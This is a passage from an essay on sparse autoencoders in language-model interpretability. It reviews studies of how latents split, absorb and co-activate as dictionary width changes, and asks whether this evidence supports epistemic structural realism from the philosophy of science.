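But accurate reconstruction doesn't determine the coordinates, the list of activations that each SAE assigns to a point. Suppose that the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. One SAE represents the circle with two perpendicular latents, using its constant offset to keep their activations positive. Another has a separate latent for each day, which fires at strength 1 for that day only. Both reconstruct the seven points perfectly. In the first SAE's coordinates, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday, 1.56 from Wednesday and 1.95 from Thursday. In the second SAE's coordinates, every day is 1.41 from every other,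 so the order of the week is found only in the decoder directions and not in the activations.

Strong alignment therefore goes beyond reconstruction if the coordinates preserve such distances, but it could also mean that the SAEs tile the manifold in similar ways. The paper reports the pattern only in words and a plot, and doesn't compare it with a random network. The SAEs also differ in design, sparsity and sometimes width (32,768 or 65,536 latents), and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

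### Similar spaces in different models

Lan and colleagues looked for shared geometry between SAEs from different language models, whose individual directions can't be compared. They compared the paired latents using SVCCA, which reduces each set of decoder vectors to its main directions and finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the two sets. The score was 0.70 for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Groups of latents for a single topic also scored well. For example, 24 pairs of emotion latents in two small Pythia models scored 0.83, and shuffling the pairs reduced the score to 0.15.

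Agreement about distances was much weaker. In the same Gemma comparison, the correlation between the two lists of pairwise distances was 0.195. The correlation was only 0.25 even between a base version of Gemma and its fine-tuned version, where SVCCA gave 0.84. One likely reason is that most pairs of latents are nearly perpendicular, so their distances are almost equal and the ranking is largely noise. The weaker agreement also fits the seed study, in which a shared space was easier to find than shared arrangements within it.

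These scores describe a minority of latents, since typically only about 20 per cent of the pairs remained after filtering. They also bear on a different claim, that two networks have similar geometry, which could be true even if widening an SAE rearranged everything.

### When only the width changes

Agreement across seeds is still relevant to width, because a wider SAE also starts from new random weights, so subspaces that don't survive a change of seed are unlikely to survive a change of width. Those that do may still not survive a change of width, because a wider dictionary also has more latents to distribute.

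Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs of three widths on three models. They compared each SAE only with others of the same width, so their figures measure how reproducible the SAEs are at each width, not what carries over from one width to the next. The table gives the percentage of stable latents for some of the layers they tested, with the percentage of unstable latents in brackets.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
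|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 (21.9) | 35.6 (16.1) | 38.7 (8.8) |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7 (8.0) | 44.0 (6.6) | 43.2 (5.1) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1 (13.6) | 55.8 (10.9) | 63.4 (4.9) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3 (6.2) | 56.9 (9.6) | 31.6 (46.8) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1 (0.5) | 62.9 (0.8) | 50.9 (2.0) |

Width had no consistent effect on the share of stable latents. Between the smallest and largest SAEs, that share fell in seven of the nine layers tested and rose in the other two. At the largest width, nearly half of the latents in layer 7 of Pythia were unstable, but almost none in layer 4 were. The figures for layer 7 of GPT-2 at the smallest width differ somewhat from those of the main experiment.

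There is little direct evidence about the effect of width. The manifold comparison mixes width with other differences, and Lan and colleagues varied the width of their SAEs while comparing two different Pythia models. Only two small cases have measured cosines, and their results are opposite. In Llama, the latents for threats to humanity stay close together at both widths. In Gemini, the latents for prefixes that Peng and colleagues studied move apart until a typical pair is no closer than chance.

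The limit on active latents may explain the difference, since it doubled along with the width in Gemini but stayed at 50 in Llama. Fifty is far below the roughly 200 at which decoder directions began to crowd together in a smaller Llama model. The cluster of threats may therefore look the same at both widths because both SAEs mix related features in the same way. If so, the cluster would loosen at either width if more latents could fire, and its persistence would be weak evidence of how Llama arranges these concepts.

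## Co-activation: which latents fire together at each width

Splitting and absorption both change when latents fire, so they also change which latents fire together. Raw co-activation would therefore differ between a narrow and a wide dictionary even if the relationships among the network's own features stayed the same.

### What absorption does to a pair of latents

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 tokens start with S, and 20 of those are "short". Absorption leaves the S latent firing on the other 80, which lowers $\phi$ between it and the "short" latent from +0.43 to −0.04, so the two look almost unrelated. But if we count them as one family that fires whenever either latent does, the family still fires on the same 100 tokens.

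The family's correlations with other latents don't change either. Suppose a latent for capitalised words fires on 200 tokens, including 40 of the words starting with S but none of the occurrences of "short". Its $\phi$ with the family is 0.17 before and after absorption, while its $\phi$ with the S latent alone rises from 0.17 to 0.22.

Any stability in co-activation is therefore at the level of families. In this example it is guaranteed, because absorption by definition means that the child fires where the parent has stopped firing. The stability would be evidence only if researchers had identified the family without looking at when its members fire.

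### Exclusion and independence

An absorbed pair is hard to recognise from $\phi$ because $\phi$ depends only on proportions, not on the number of tokens. If the two latents fired independently, they would coincide on about 1.6 of the 1,000 tokens, so the observed count of zero is unsurprising. Over a million tokens they would coincide about 1,600 times by chance, and a count of zero would be overwhelming evidence that they exclude each other, but $\phi$ would still be −0.04.

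*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses a measure that separates the two cases, the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between two latents after allowing for all the others. With only two latents it has a simple form,

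$$J = \tfrac14 \log\frac{n_{11}n_{00}}{n_{10}n_{01}} .$$

For a million tokens in the same proportions as above, and with half a count added to each number to avoid dividing by zero, $J$ is about +3.3 before absorption and −2.0 after it. (The sizes depend on the number of tokens, since one of the counts is zero in each case, but the signs don't.)

The sign of the coupling depends on how the SAE represents a concept. If a few latents jointly span a manifold, they fire together and their couplings are mostly positive. If each latent covers its own part of the manifold, the couplings are strongly negative. Dilution gives a mixture of both. The paper treats strong couplings of either sign as links, so a group of latents could stay together while an SAE switched between the first two arrangements. That would be an odd kind of retention, because the couplings within the group would change sign.

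On synthetic data, the groups found in this way matched the known manifolds. In one SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, they included temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers had already found using labelled examples, and a new group for measurement error in scientific text. But the fact that two latents never fire together is weak evidence that they belong in the same group, since unrelated latents, such as those for "short" and "Paris", never fire on the same token either. The researchers call this kind of recovery unreliable because latents that respond to several things blur the statistics. They also looked for groups within single SAEs and didn't test whether the groups recur at another width.

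### Lobes and families

*The Geometry of Concepts* gives the best-known map of co-activation. It used a layer 12 SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, and recorded which latents fired in the same block of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. It then grouped latents that tended to fire in the same blocks, calling the groups lobes by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one for chat and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

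The lobes also occupy different regions of the space of decoder directions. The researchers regrouped the latents by decoder cosine similarity alone, and the agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a latent's lobe from its decoder direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. Of the five measures of co-occurrence they tried, $\phi$ matched the geometry best.

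These figures rule out chance, but they don't show how strong the match is, because with 16,000 latents even a modest relation would be many standard deviations from zero. The division into lobes is less informative than the match. Code and English prose seldom share a block of text, so almost any dictionary trained on such documents, at any width, should have a lobe for code. It would be more interesting to know whether the match between co-activation and decoder directions persists at other widths, but the lobe study used only one.

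O'Neill and colleagues compared SAEs of several sizes for scientific abstracts, grouping latents into families based on co-activation. In a typical family, the children fire with the parent but rarely with each other. The researchers measured how much more often latents fire together within families than across them.

| Latents | Active per abstract | Astronomy | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
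| 3,072 | 16 | 5.13 | 8.35 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 4.72 | 7.33 |
| 9,216 | 64 | 2.00 | 1.78 |

Nearly all of the drop in the ratio comes at the last increase in dictionary size, where the proportion of active latents also changes. An average latent fires on one abstract in 192 in the two smaller SAEs and on one in 144 in the largest. At the higher rate, unrelated latents would fire together by chance about 1.8 times as often, which tends to pull the ratio towards 1. When O'Neill and colleagues weighted co-activation by how strongly the latents fire, the machine learning ratio rose instead, from 0.89 to 2.57. The drop is therefore poor evidence that width weakens families. The results aren't good evidence that families persist either, because the researchers built new families for each SAE and didn't match them across sizes.

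### Fewer and smaller clusters

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom covered a much larger range of widths, using seven SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They counted co-activation on single tokens instead of long blocks. For each pair of latents, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed the weak links and looked at the clusters that remained.

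Most latents were in no cluster. Clustered latents could often still be interpreted individually, but some made more sense as a group. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together on "many of", and their relative strengths vary as the text goes from "many of" to "almost all of". In other clusters, latents for different senses of a word fire together when the sense is unclear.

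As the dictionaries got wider, latents fired together less often. Clusters of co-activating latents became smaller and included a smaller share of the latents, though that share eventually levelled off. Clarke and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that latents in wide SAEs can be interpreted more independently of each other.

Splitting could produce some of the same pattern simply because of how Jaccard similarity is calculated. Suppose the S latent, which fires on 100 tokens, splits into two latents that fire on 50 each, and each shares 20 tokens with the latent for capitalised words. The Jaccard similarity with the capitals latent drops from 0.15 to 0.09, even though 40 per cent of the tokens are capitalised in both cases. The cut-off for weak links also varied between SAEs, because Clarke and colleagues chose it to keep every cluster to at most 200 members, which is a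 quarter of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4 per cent of the widest.

They also compared the counts with what independent latents would give, and found that pairs firing together more often than chance became less common in wider SAEs. Rarer firing does not explain this as easily, since in the example the S latent and its two replacements each fire with the capitals latent twice as often as chance. But each split adds a pair of siblings that never fire together, and each absorption removes a parent-child pair that did. The trend is therefore what we would expect if the same families were present at every width and their members increasingly fired on different inputs, but it is equally compatible with the families breaking up. Telling these apart would require following particular families from one width to the next.

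### Roots and leaves across four dictionaries

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, linked latents of different widths in a single graph. They trained four dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary reconstructs the activations on its own. A latent can have no parents, one parent or several. To count as a latent's parents, a set of latents must fire together on most of the tokens where the child fires, and their summed contributions must resemble the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide.

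A latent with children but no parents is a root, and one with parents but no children is a leaf. The table gives the shares of roots and leaves in the narrowest and widest dictionaries of each experiment.

| Model and text | Width | Roots | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, general text | 2,048 | 27.29% | 6.49% |
| | 16,384 | 5.94% | 18.85% |
| Gemma, medical abstracts | 2,048 | 34.28% | 4.74% |
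| | 16,384 | 4.72% | 19.46% |
| Qwen, general text | 16,384 | 20.06% | 12.34% |
| | 32,768 | 13.77% | 15.32% |

In each case the narrower dictionary has more roots and the wider one has more leaves. This fits the usual account of splitting.

However, whether a latent is a root or a leaf depends on which other dictionaries are in the comparison, so knowing only that it is a root tells us little about it. At 16,384 latents, most of the Gemma dictionaries have few roots, while the Qwen dictionary has more roots than leaves. The models differ, but 16,384 is also the largest width in one graph and the smallest in the other.

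Firing rates alone would also push the results in this direction. About 50 latents are active on each token at every width, so an average latent fires on 2.4 per cent of tokens in the narrowest Gemma dictionary and 0.3 per cent in the widest. A parent has to fire on most of its child's tokens, which is easier for latents that fire often. The paper doesn't report what roles random latents with the same firing rates would have.

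Only 0.33 per cent of the links connect latents in the same dictionary, although the method allows such links and random linking would produce about 38 per cent. This gap is harder to explain by firing rates. The likely reason is the limit on active latents. Firing a general latent alongside a specific one in the same dictionary uses up part of that limit, so Dorrell's theory predicts that an optimal dictionary avoids it. Latents in separate dictionaries don't share a limit, so comparing two dictionaries can reveal a hierarchy that neither shows on its own.

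It is less clear how far the network is responsible for these links, because training alternates between building the graph and adjusting the latents to fit it. The number of latents with parents grew from 3,125 to 7,091 during this process. When Shen and colleagues looked for the same kinds of relation in an ordinary SAE, only 72 per cent of the single-parent relations and 33 per cent of the multi-parent ones gave reliable predictions on new activations, compared with 99.8 and 97 per cent in their own. In the finished graph, 65 per cent of latents still have no links.

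The same paper gives a small example of an SAE recovering units without most of their relations. In synthetic data with 24 known features, an earlier hierarchical SAE learned 23 of the features but found the right parents for only 2 of the 16 that had parents.

### Whether the hierarchies are meaningful

A graph of parent and child latents can look convincing without meaning much. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a hierarchy and tests six SAE designs against them on image data. Some requirements concern meaning, such as that children should be more specific than their parents and siblings should resemble each other. Others concern activity. When a child fires, its parent should fire too, usually at least as strongly. An active parent should often have an active child, and the strengths of the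 two should rise and fall together.

Ordinary SAEs with a fixed number of active latents did well on meaning, with about a third of their latents fitting into a hierarchy, mostly of two levels. They did badly on activity, because child latents seldom fired with their parents. When both did fire, stronger child activation tended to go with weaker parent activation, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had less ordinary absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. In a design that builds the hierarchy in, latents fired in the required pattern but their meanings were close to unrelated.

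For every design except that one, the researchers had to build the graph themselves by linking a child to a parent if the parent is usually active when the child is. Hierarchies extracted this way omit fully absorbed pairs, because in those pairs the parent is not active when the child is.

The graphs also depend heavily on the SAE. For images encoded by CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, the graph had about 2,120 latents with the ordinary SAE and 1,010 with a Matryoshka SAE of the kind that nests dictionaries. The graph was empty with a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones have left over. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that such a dictionary can hold very similar latents as long as they don't fire on the same input. The designs differed in much the same way on two other image encoders, which led Grandien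 and colleagues to blame most of the trouble on how SAEs are trained. This favours the structural idealist, because the relations changed with the SAE even though the network stayed the same.

Some of the links must still come from the network. One group put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables under a single parent. They look different, but English captions use "pool" for all of them, and CLIP was trained on captions. An SAE trained on the images themselves would have had no basis for connecting them.

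The size of each graph hardly changed across three random seeds (2,120 ± 42 latents for the ordinary SAE). But graphs from two seeds could have the same number of latents and links and still connect different concepts.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to group a wide SAE's latents into families and then check whether the families fire together as a narrower SAE's latents do. Clarke and colleagues come closest, but their results concern the number and size of clusters at each width. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, knew of no earlier work that compared SAE co-occurrence graphs using graph kernels, which score the similarity of whole graphs. Each of their own graphs connects the tokens around a single latent's activations, and all the graphs come from one SAE.

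*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a suitable set of SAEs, made for studying splitting, with six widths from 16,384 to 524,288 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty weights match across widths, but L0 may not, so one would also have to select SAEs with similar L0. It would be sensible to leave out the small cluster of latents that fire extremely often at every width, because they fire together with everything.

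Grouping is the hardest part. A cosine threshold of 0.7 would miss absorbing latents, whose cosine with the parent's direction is often about 0.1. Grouping each wide latent with the narrow latent that fires on the same tokens would catch them but make the result circular. One way round this is to use direction and typical strength but ignore timing. Let $m_i$ be latent $i$'s average activation when it fires. A wide latent $j$ joins the family of a narrow latent $i$ if

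$$\frac{m_j}{m_i}\cos(d_j,d_i)\ge 0.5 ,$$

which roughly means that it supplies at least half as much of $i$'s direction as $i$ itself does. The "short" latent should pass, since it aligned with "starts with S" about a fifth as well as the letter's own latent but fired about five times as strongly. Latents should be free to join more than one family, given that almost a quarter of the latents with parents in Shen and colleagues' graph had several. The 0.5 is arbitrary, so the test would need a range of thresholds.

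One would then compute $\phi$ on fresh text for every pair of narrow latents and for the corresponding pair of families, and correlate the two lists. This has to exclude pairs of families that share a member, because they fire together automatically. Narrow latents with a one-to-one match in the wide SAE need a separate score, because structural realism makes a distinctive prediction only about the rest.

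A good null model would keep the size of every family but replace each member with a random latent that fires about equally often. This is better than shuffling each latent's activations across tokens, which is too weak a null because nearly any grouping would beat it. A second narrow SAE, trained with a different seed and grouped by the same rule, would control for width.

The result would count against stable relations if, for narrow latents without a match, the real families scored no better than the random ones, or if their score kept falling towards the random families' score as the wide SAE grew from 2 to 32 times the width of the narrow one. A high score would need two further checks. The first is to repeat the test on a network with random weights. The second is to replace each family with a simple detector that fires when the activation vector points far enough along the narrow latent's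 direction, because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations and might agree for that reason alone. If the detectors did as well as the families, the agreement would be evidence about the activations but not about the wide dictionary.

Interventions could provide a test that doesn't rely on correlations. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* reports that switching off groups of co-active latents for a country, or for a relation such as a country's capital, changes a model's answers in predictable ways. One could switch off a latent from a narrow autoencoder, then switch off the family that replaces it in a wider one, and compare the effects on the model's output. If the effects differed, the family would be a poor replacement for the latent, even if the two had similar firing patterns.

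## Does the evidence support epistemic structural realism?

Nobody appears to have published an argument for epistemic structural realism (ESR) based on SAEs of different widths. One can construct such an argument by adapting the historical one that Frigg and Votsis set out for physics:

1. As SAEs get wider, some relations among latents survive even where the latents themselves do not.
2. Whatever survives a change of width is probably true of the network, and whatever does not survive is probably an artefact of the SAE.
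3. The surviving relations go beyond what accurate reconstruction guarantees.
4. We can specify these relations without knowing what the latents represent.

Comparing SAEs of different widths would then give us knowledge of the relations among a network's features, but not of the features themselves.

The argument does not succeed on present evidence. Researchers have hardly tested premise 1 on the latents it concerns, and premise 2 has counterexamples. Premises 3 and 4 are defensible only in versions that give up part of what structural realists wanted.

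### Do relations outlast units?

Structural realists about physics claim that *only* a theory's structure and its empirical content survive. The corresponding claim about SAEs is false, since 73 per cent of the 4,096 latents in one SAE had a counterpart in every wider one.

Stathis Psillos made a similar objection about optics. As Frigg and Votsis report, he lists three assumptions that Fresnel used to derive his equations and that Maxwell's theory kept: a minimal mechanical assumption, the conservation of energy, and a geometrical analysis of light rays at the boundary between two media. Psillos counts all three as non-structural, which some structural realists deny. Another reply is that such assumptions would count against ESR only if they persisted through many revolutions.

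Neither reply works well for SAEs. The persistent latents survived five successive doublings of width. And if a latent with a definite direction and firing pattern counts as structure, structural realism no longer differs from realism about units.

A structural realist can fall back on the latents that lack counterparts. The best evidence about these is that unstable latents from different training runs lie in largely the same subspace, but those runs differed in random seed, not width. Nobody has grouped the unmatched latents' replacements into families and checked whether the families are related as the original latents were. When researchers measured a relation at two widths, among the latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the cosines fell almost to chance even though the latents remained. Premise 1 is therefore still open, and the little direct evidence does not favour it.

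### Widths are not successive theories

Maxwell's theory contradicts Fresnel's, since light can't be both an oscillation of an immaterial field and a vibration in an elastic solid. A wide SAE doesn't contradict a narrow one in this way, because latents for algebra and geometry are compatible with a latent for mathematics. The experimenter chooses the width, like the magnification of a microscope. Without a record of refuted dictionaries, there is no pessimistic induction for a structural realist to answer.

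Physicists can also often recover the old theory as a limiting case of the new one. An ordinary wide SAE has no setting that turns it back into the narrow one. Dropping the later latents of a Matryoshka SAE does leave a working smaller dictionary, but the SAE is trained to have this property.

The best reply is to replace the appeal to history with an appeal to invariance, which doesn't require anything to have been refuted. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick the idea that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. For example, the length of a moving object depends on the observer's frame of reference, but the interval between two events in space-time does not. Lopez-Paz counts Poincaré's structural realism as a version of this idea and applies it to machine learning, though not to SAEs. If the idea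 were extended to SAEs, a change of width would be one transformation among several.

The cosine between two children of one parent can change without affecting the SAE's reconstruction or which latents fire. By the invariance standard, that cosine resembles absolute velocity in Newtonian mechanics, which changes with the frame of reference while every observable result stays the same. The subspace that the parent and children span does not change, so by the same standard there is more reason to consider it real.

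But invariance depends on which transformations are admissible, and Lopez-Paz concedes that there is no recipe for choosing them. If only changes of width count, principal components qualify as objective, because changing the width never alters them. If changes of dataset count too, most principal components fail, and SAE latents do considerably better. The stricter test therefore favours some of the *units*, which does not support structural realism.

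It also matters how different the descriptions are. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each kind of SAE imposes its own assumptions about how a network encodes concepts. If so, two SAE designs resemble rival theories more than two widths of the same design do. Larger changes of method may be even closer to theory change. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, elsiejang1 highlights an analysis by Lee Sharkey that applies Thomas Kuhn's idea of scientific paradigms to interpretability.

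Relations don't reliably survive a change in SAE design. For the same image encoder, one design gave a hierarchy of about 2,000 latents and another gave none. But SAEs of several designs agreed well about inputs from a single manifold. Whether a relation survives seems to depend on which relation it is, so a general claim that structure survives is too broad.

The second half of premise 2, that failure to survive indicates an artefact, is weaker than the first. The general latent for words starting with "a" stopped firing on most of them at one width and fired on nearly all of them again at a larger one. Ablation also showed that a language model uses the "starts with S" component when spelling "short", even though the corresponding latent does not fire. Frigg and Votsis cite an argument that survival is neither necessary nor sufficient for approximate truth in physics either. Survival is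 at most a sign of truth, and one has to check what else could have caused it.

### How much does accurate reconstruction guarantee?

All the SAEs in a series learn to rebuild the same activations, so they are bound to agree about something. Suppose that two SAEs reconstruct every activation vector to within a distance $\varepsilon$. Their reconstructions of any input $x$ are then within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

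$$\Big|\,\lVert \hat a(x)-\hat a(y)\rVert-\lVert \hat a'(x)-\hat a'(y)\rVert\,\Big|\le 4\varepsilon .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the two SAEs must agree on the distances between inputs, whatever latents they use. This agreement is only retained empirical content, which Worrall thought insufficient for realism.

Real SAEs are too inaccurate for the bound to guarantee much. An SAE that explains 89 per cent of the variance has a typical error of about 0.33 times the typical length of an activation vector (measured from the mean). Four times that error is 1.33, while two unrelated vectors are typically 1.41 apart. In practice the agreement will be much better than this worst case, but the bound does not guarantee that.

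However, even perfect reconstruction does not determine the relations among latents. In the earlier example of a parent and child feature, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but one has two perpendicular latents that fire together, while the other has two latents with a cosine of 0.71 that never fire together. So if a relation among latents does recur across widths, it can be more than retained empirical content.

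Relations among *families* of latents are partly guaranteed, however. Suppose that a wide SAE replaces latent 1 with a family $F$ and leaves every other latent as it was. If both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives, for every input,

$$\sum_{j\in F} z_j\,d_j = z_1\,d_1 .$$

Some member of the family must fire whenever latent 1 would have fired, and unless the members' contributions cancel out, none fires at any other time. The family therefore fires together with the remaining latents exactly as often as latent 1 did. In the simplest case of splitting, then, the result a structural realist hopes for follows from reconstruction. That result would be informative only where many latents change at once and no such equation holds.

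A structural realist can fairly reply that physics has the same problem. Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories had to fit the same measurements of reflected light, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues that mathematical structures with an empirical interpretation describe only the phenomena. But realists in physics can also appeal to novel predictions, meaning predictions of results that the theory was not built to fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them hold that only these predictions support realism. An SAE is built to reconstruct activations, so accurate reconstruction is not a novel prediction in this sense, even on text that the SAE has not seen.

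The effects of interventions are a better counterpart to novel predictions, because the usual training loss doesn't measure them. If switching off a narrow latent and switching off its family had the same effect on the model's answers, the match would show more than a good fit to one layer's activations, since the answers also depend on the later layers. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a similar standard, that a model's true features should be a property of its weights and recognisable without access to the full dataset, and expresses uncertainty about whether SAE latents meet it.

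### Newman's objection

The claim that the latents of two SAEs stand in relations with the same structure is nearly empty if we don't say which relations. The mathematician Max Newman showed this for claims of this kind in 1928, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's argument that we can know only the structure of the physical world.

An experimenter can list the pairs of latents that often fire together in an SAE with 512 latents. They can then choose any 512 latents from a wider SAE, number both sets from 1 to 512, and define a relation $R$ that holds between two latents in the wider SAE exactly when the latents with the same numbers in the narrow SAE are a pair on the list. $R$ has the same structure as co-firing in the narrow SAE. This works for any wider SAE, even one trained on a different network. The claim that *some* relation with this structure exists could be false only if the second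 SAE had fewer than 512 latents, and the experimenter knew how many it would have before training it.

A more sophisticated version of structuralism uses Ramsey sentences, which replace a theory's terms for unobservable things with "there is something such that". Frigg and Votsis give the example of a theory that radium atoms undergoing radioactive decay cause clicks in a Geiger counter. Its Ramsey sentence is "there are two properties such that anything with both causes clicks in a Geiger counter". Newman's problem applies to this version too, because a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches everything observable and contains the right number of unobservable objects.

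Several philosophers deny that this is fatal. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that the charge of triviality does not show that structural claims are uninformative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes a reading of Russell on which we know only how many things there are from one on which we know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, which is far from trivial. Co-firing illustrates the second reading. A set of 512 latents contains 130,816 pairs, so there are $2^{130,816}$ possible lists of pairs that fire together. Someone who knows the actual list knows a great deal, even without a label for any latent.

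That person also knows that the relation is co-firing. Naming the relation is the obvious way to answer Newman's objection, and it is easier for SAEs than for physics. In physics, one has to say which relations among unobservable things are real and which are artificial, and Frigg and Votsis doubt that anyone has done this using structure alone. For SAEs, anyone can compute cosine and co-firing, and researchers chose these measures before comparing the dictionaries. But researchers also have to decide in advance how to group latents, or the claim of shared structure becomes trivial again.

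This means giving up pure structuralism, because we now know what the relation is as well as its form. Russell made much the same concession in a letter to Newman, where he accepted the objection and said that he had been assuming more than structure all along.

Naming a formula may also not be enough. Stemeroff, in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure*, argues that an equation represents something physical only within a wider theoretical framework, which may not survive along with the equation. Cosines raise the same worry, because the same formula can measure different things. When too few latents are allowed to fire, a high cosine between two latents can mean that they are mixtures of the same features. When enough are allowed to fire, it can mean that the network's own features have similar directions.

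### From latents to features

Even a named relation among latents need not hold among the network's features. Russell faced a similar gap between perceptions and their causes. He bridged it with the principles that different perceptions have different causes and that relations between perceptions mirror those between their causes. Frigg and Votsis describe a reply to Newman that relies on the second principle, since it identifies the unknown relations as the causes of the ones we perceive.

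Both principles fail in known cases if we substitute latents for perceptions and features for causes. SAEs trained on synthetic data sometimes had two latents for one feature, so different latents can have the same cause. Under absorption, the relations between latents don't mirror those between features, because a child feature always occurs with its parent but their latents never fire together. So Russell's method of inferring unknown relations from known ones is unreliable where features form hierarchies.

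Another way to block the triviality result is to add claims about necessity and lawful dependence to a theory's Ramsey sentence, as Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest. Frigg and Votsis object that it is unclear how to justify such additions in physics. In a neural network, researchers can test many of them directly by changing an activation and observing the output.

Sparse coding also suggests a way to avoid Newman's objection, but it leads away from ESR. The claim that there are $M$ directions such that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ of them with positive weights names no feature and has the form of a Ramsey sentence, yet most sets of vectors do not satisfy it. It avoids triviality because it keeps one interpreted operation, vector addition, which applies both to the measured activations and to the hypothetical directions. Under the conditions of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's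 first theorem, only one set of $M$ directions satisfies the claim. A purely general description is then enough to identify the units, so there is no gap between knowing the structure and knowing the entities. These conditions do not hold for strict hierarchies.

### Can structure and nature be separated?

ESR needs a distinction between a thing's structure, which we can know, and its nature, which we can't. Psillos objects that the two form a continuum, and that a thing's nature is no less knowable than its structure.

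Frigg and Votsis answer by replacing "nature" with the more precise idea of a term's intension, which is its meaning, as distinct from its extension, which is the set of things it applies to. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different intensions. This distinction is sharp, so there is no continuum. On knowability, they suggest that scientific revolutions overthrow the intensions of theoretical terms while largely preserving their extensions.

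A latent's extension is the set of inputs on which it fires, and its intension is what its label is meant to express. Splitting fits the defence fairly well, since a family of narrower latents can cover the same inputs as the latent it replaces. Absorption fits it badly, because the S latent loses "short" and other words from its extension, while "starts with S" remains the best short description of what it is for and its direction hardly changes. In this case the intension is better preserved than the extension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the structural realist Elie Zahar holds a similar view of physics, that continuity in science lies in the intension of its concepts.

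It is also doubtful that features have a hidden nature. The philosopher Frank Jackson argues that science reveals only the causal and relational properties of physical things. He notes that if the relational properties were themselves the intrinsic natures of things, we would not have to conclude that those natures are unknowable, but he thinks it would then be mysterious what stands in the relations. This is less mysterious in a neural network, because we can inspect all of its activations and weights. Once we know what activates a direction and how later layers use it, there may be nothing more to know about it as part of a computation.

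A structural realist's best reply is that we may still not know what the direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what it is about. A latent that responds to "Paris" might represent the city or only the word, and its relations to other latents may not settle which. This limits what we can learn from SAEs, but the limit applies equally to latents that persist at every width, so it gives no reason to trust relations more than units.

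### Better descriptions of the same units

A realist about units can accept that dictionaries change and still hold that their latents refer to the same features. On one theory of reference, a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce it. "Ether" would then refer to the electromagnetic field, and an S latent would refer to the network's S feature even after the latent has acquired exceptions.

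Laudan objected that this makes successful reference too easy, because almost every term has some cause. The objection also applies to latents. The latent that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films has causes, but it would be odd to say that it refers to a single feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two finer-grained theories. Philip Kitcher holds that some uses of a term refer and others don't, while Christina McLeish holds that an abandoned term can partially refer. Kitcher's account suits an absorbed parent latent, which picks out the letter feature on some words but not others, and McLeish's suits a latent that mixes several features.

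Worrall's point that shared reference doesn't make an old description right also applies to feature labels. But realists about features are in a better position than realists about the ether. For first-letter features, a probe identifies the network's letter direction without using an SAE, and ablation shows that the model uses it. We can then check how accurately each dictionary represents that direction. For the many latents without a label or a probe, continuity of reference is still a hypothesis.

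Theory offers some support. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites results that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then separate those features. A linear transformation can change the angles between features, so two networks could share features but have different cosines between them. SAEs of different widths on the same layer share whatever transformation that layer applies, so the result gives no reason to expect their cosines to differ. Next-token prediction has the form of a classification task, but it is uncertain how well the other assumptions hold for language models.

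Semirealism, a compromise that Anjan Chakravartty developed for physics, is the view that we should believe in the properties that cause our measurements and suspend judgement about the rest. Frigg and Votsis object that in physics it is hard to say which properties those are. For a network, interventions give a workable test. A semirealist would believe in a latent, a family or a subspace to the extent that changing it has the predicted effect on the output. Semirealism fits the mixed evidence better than ESR does, because it doesn't require assuming that relations are more trustworthy than units.

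### Dictionaries as tools

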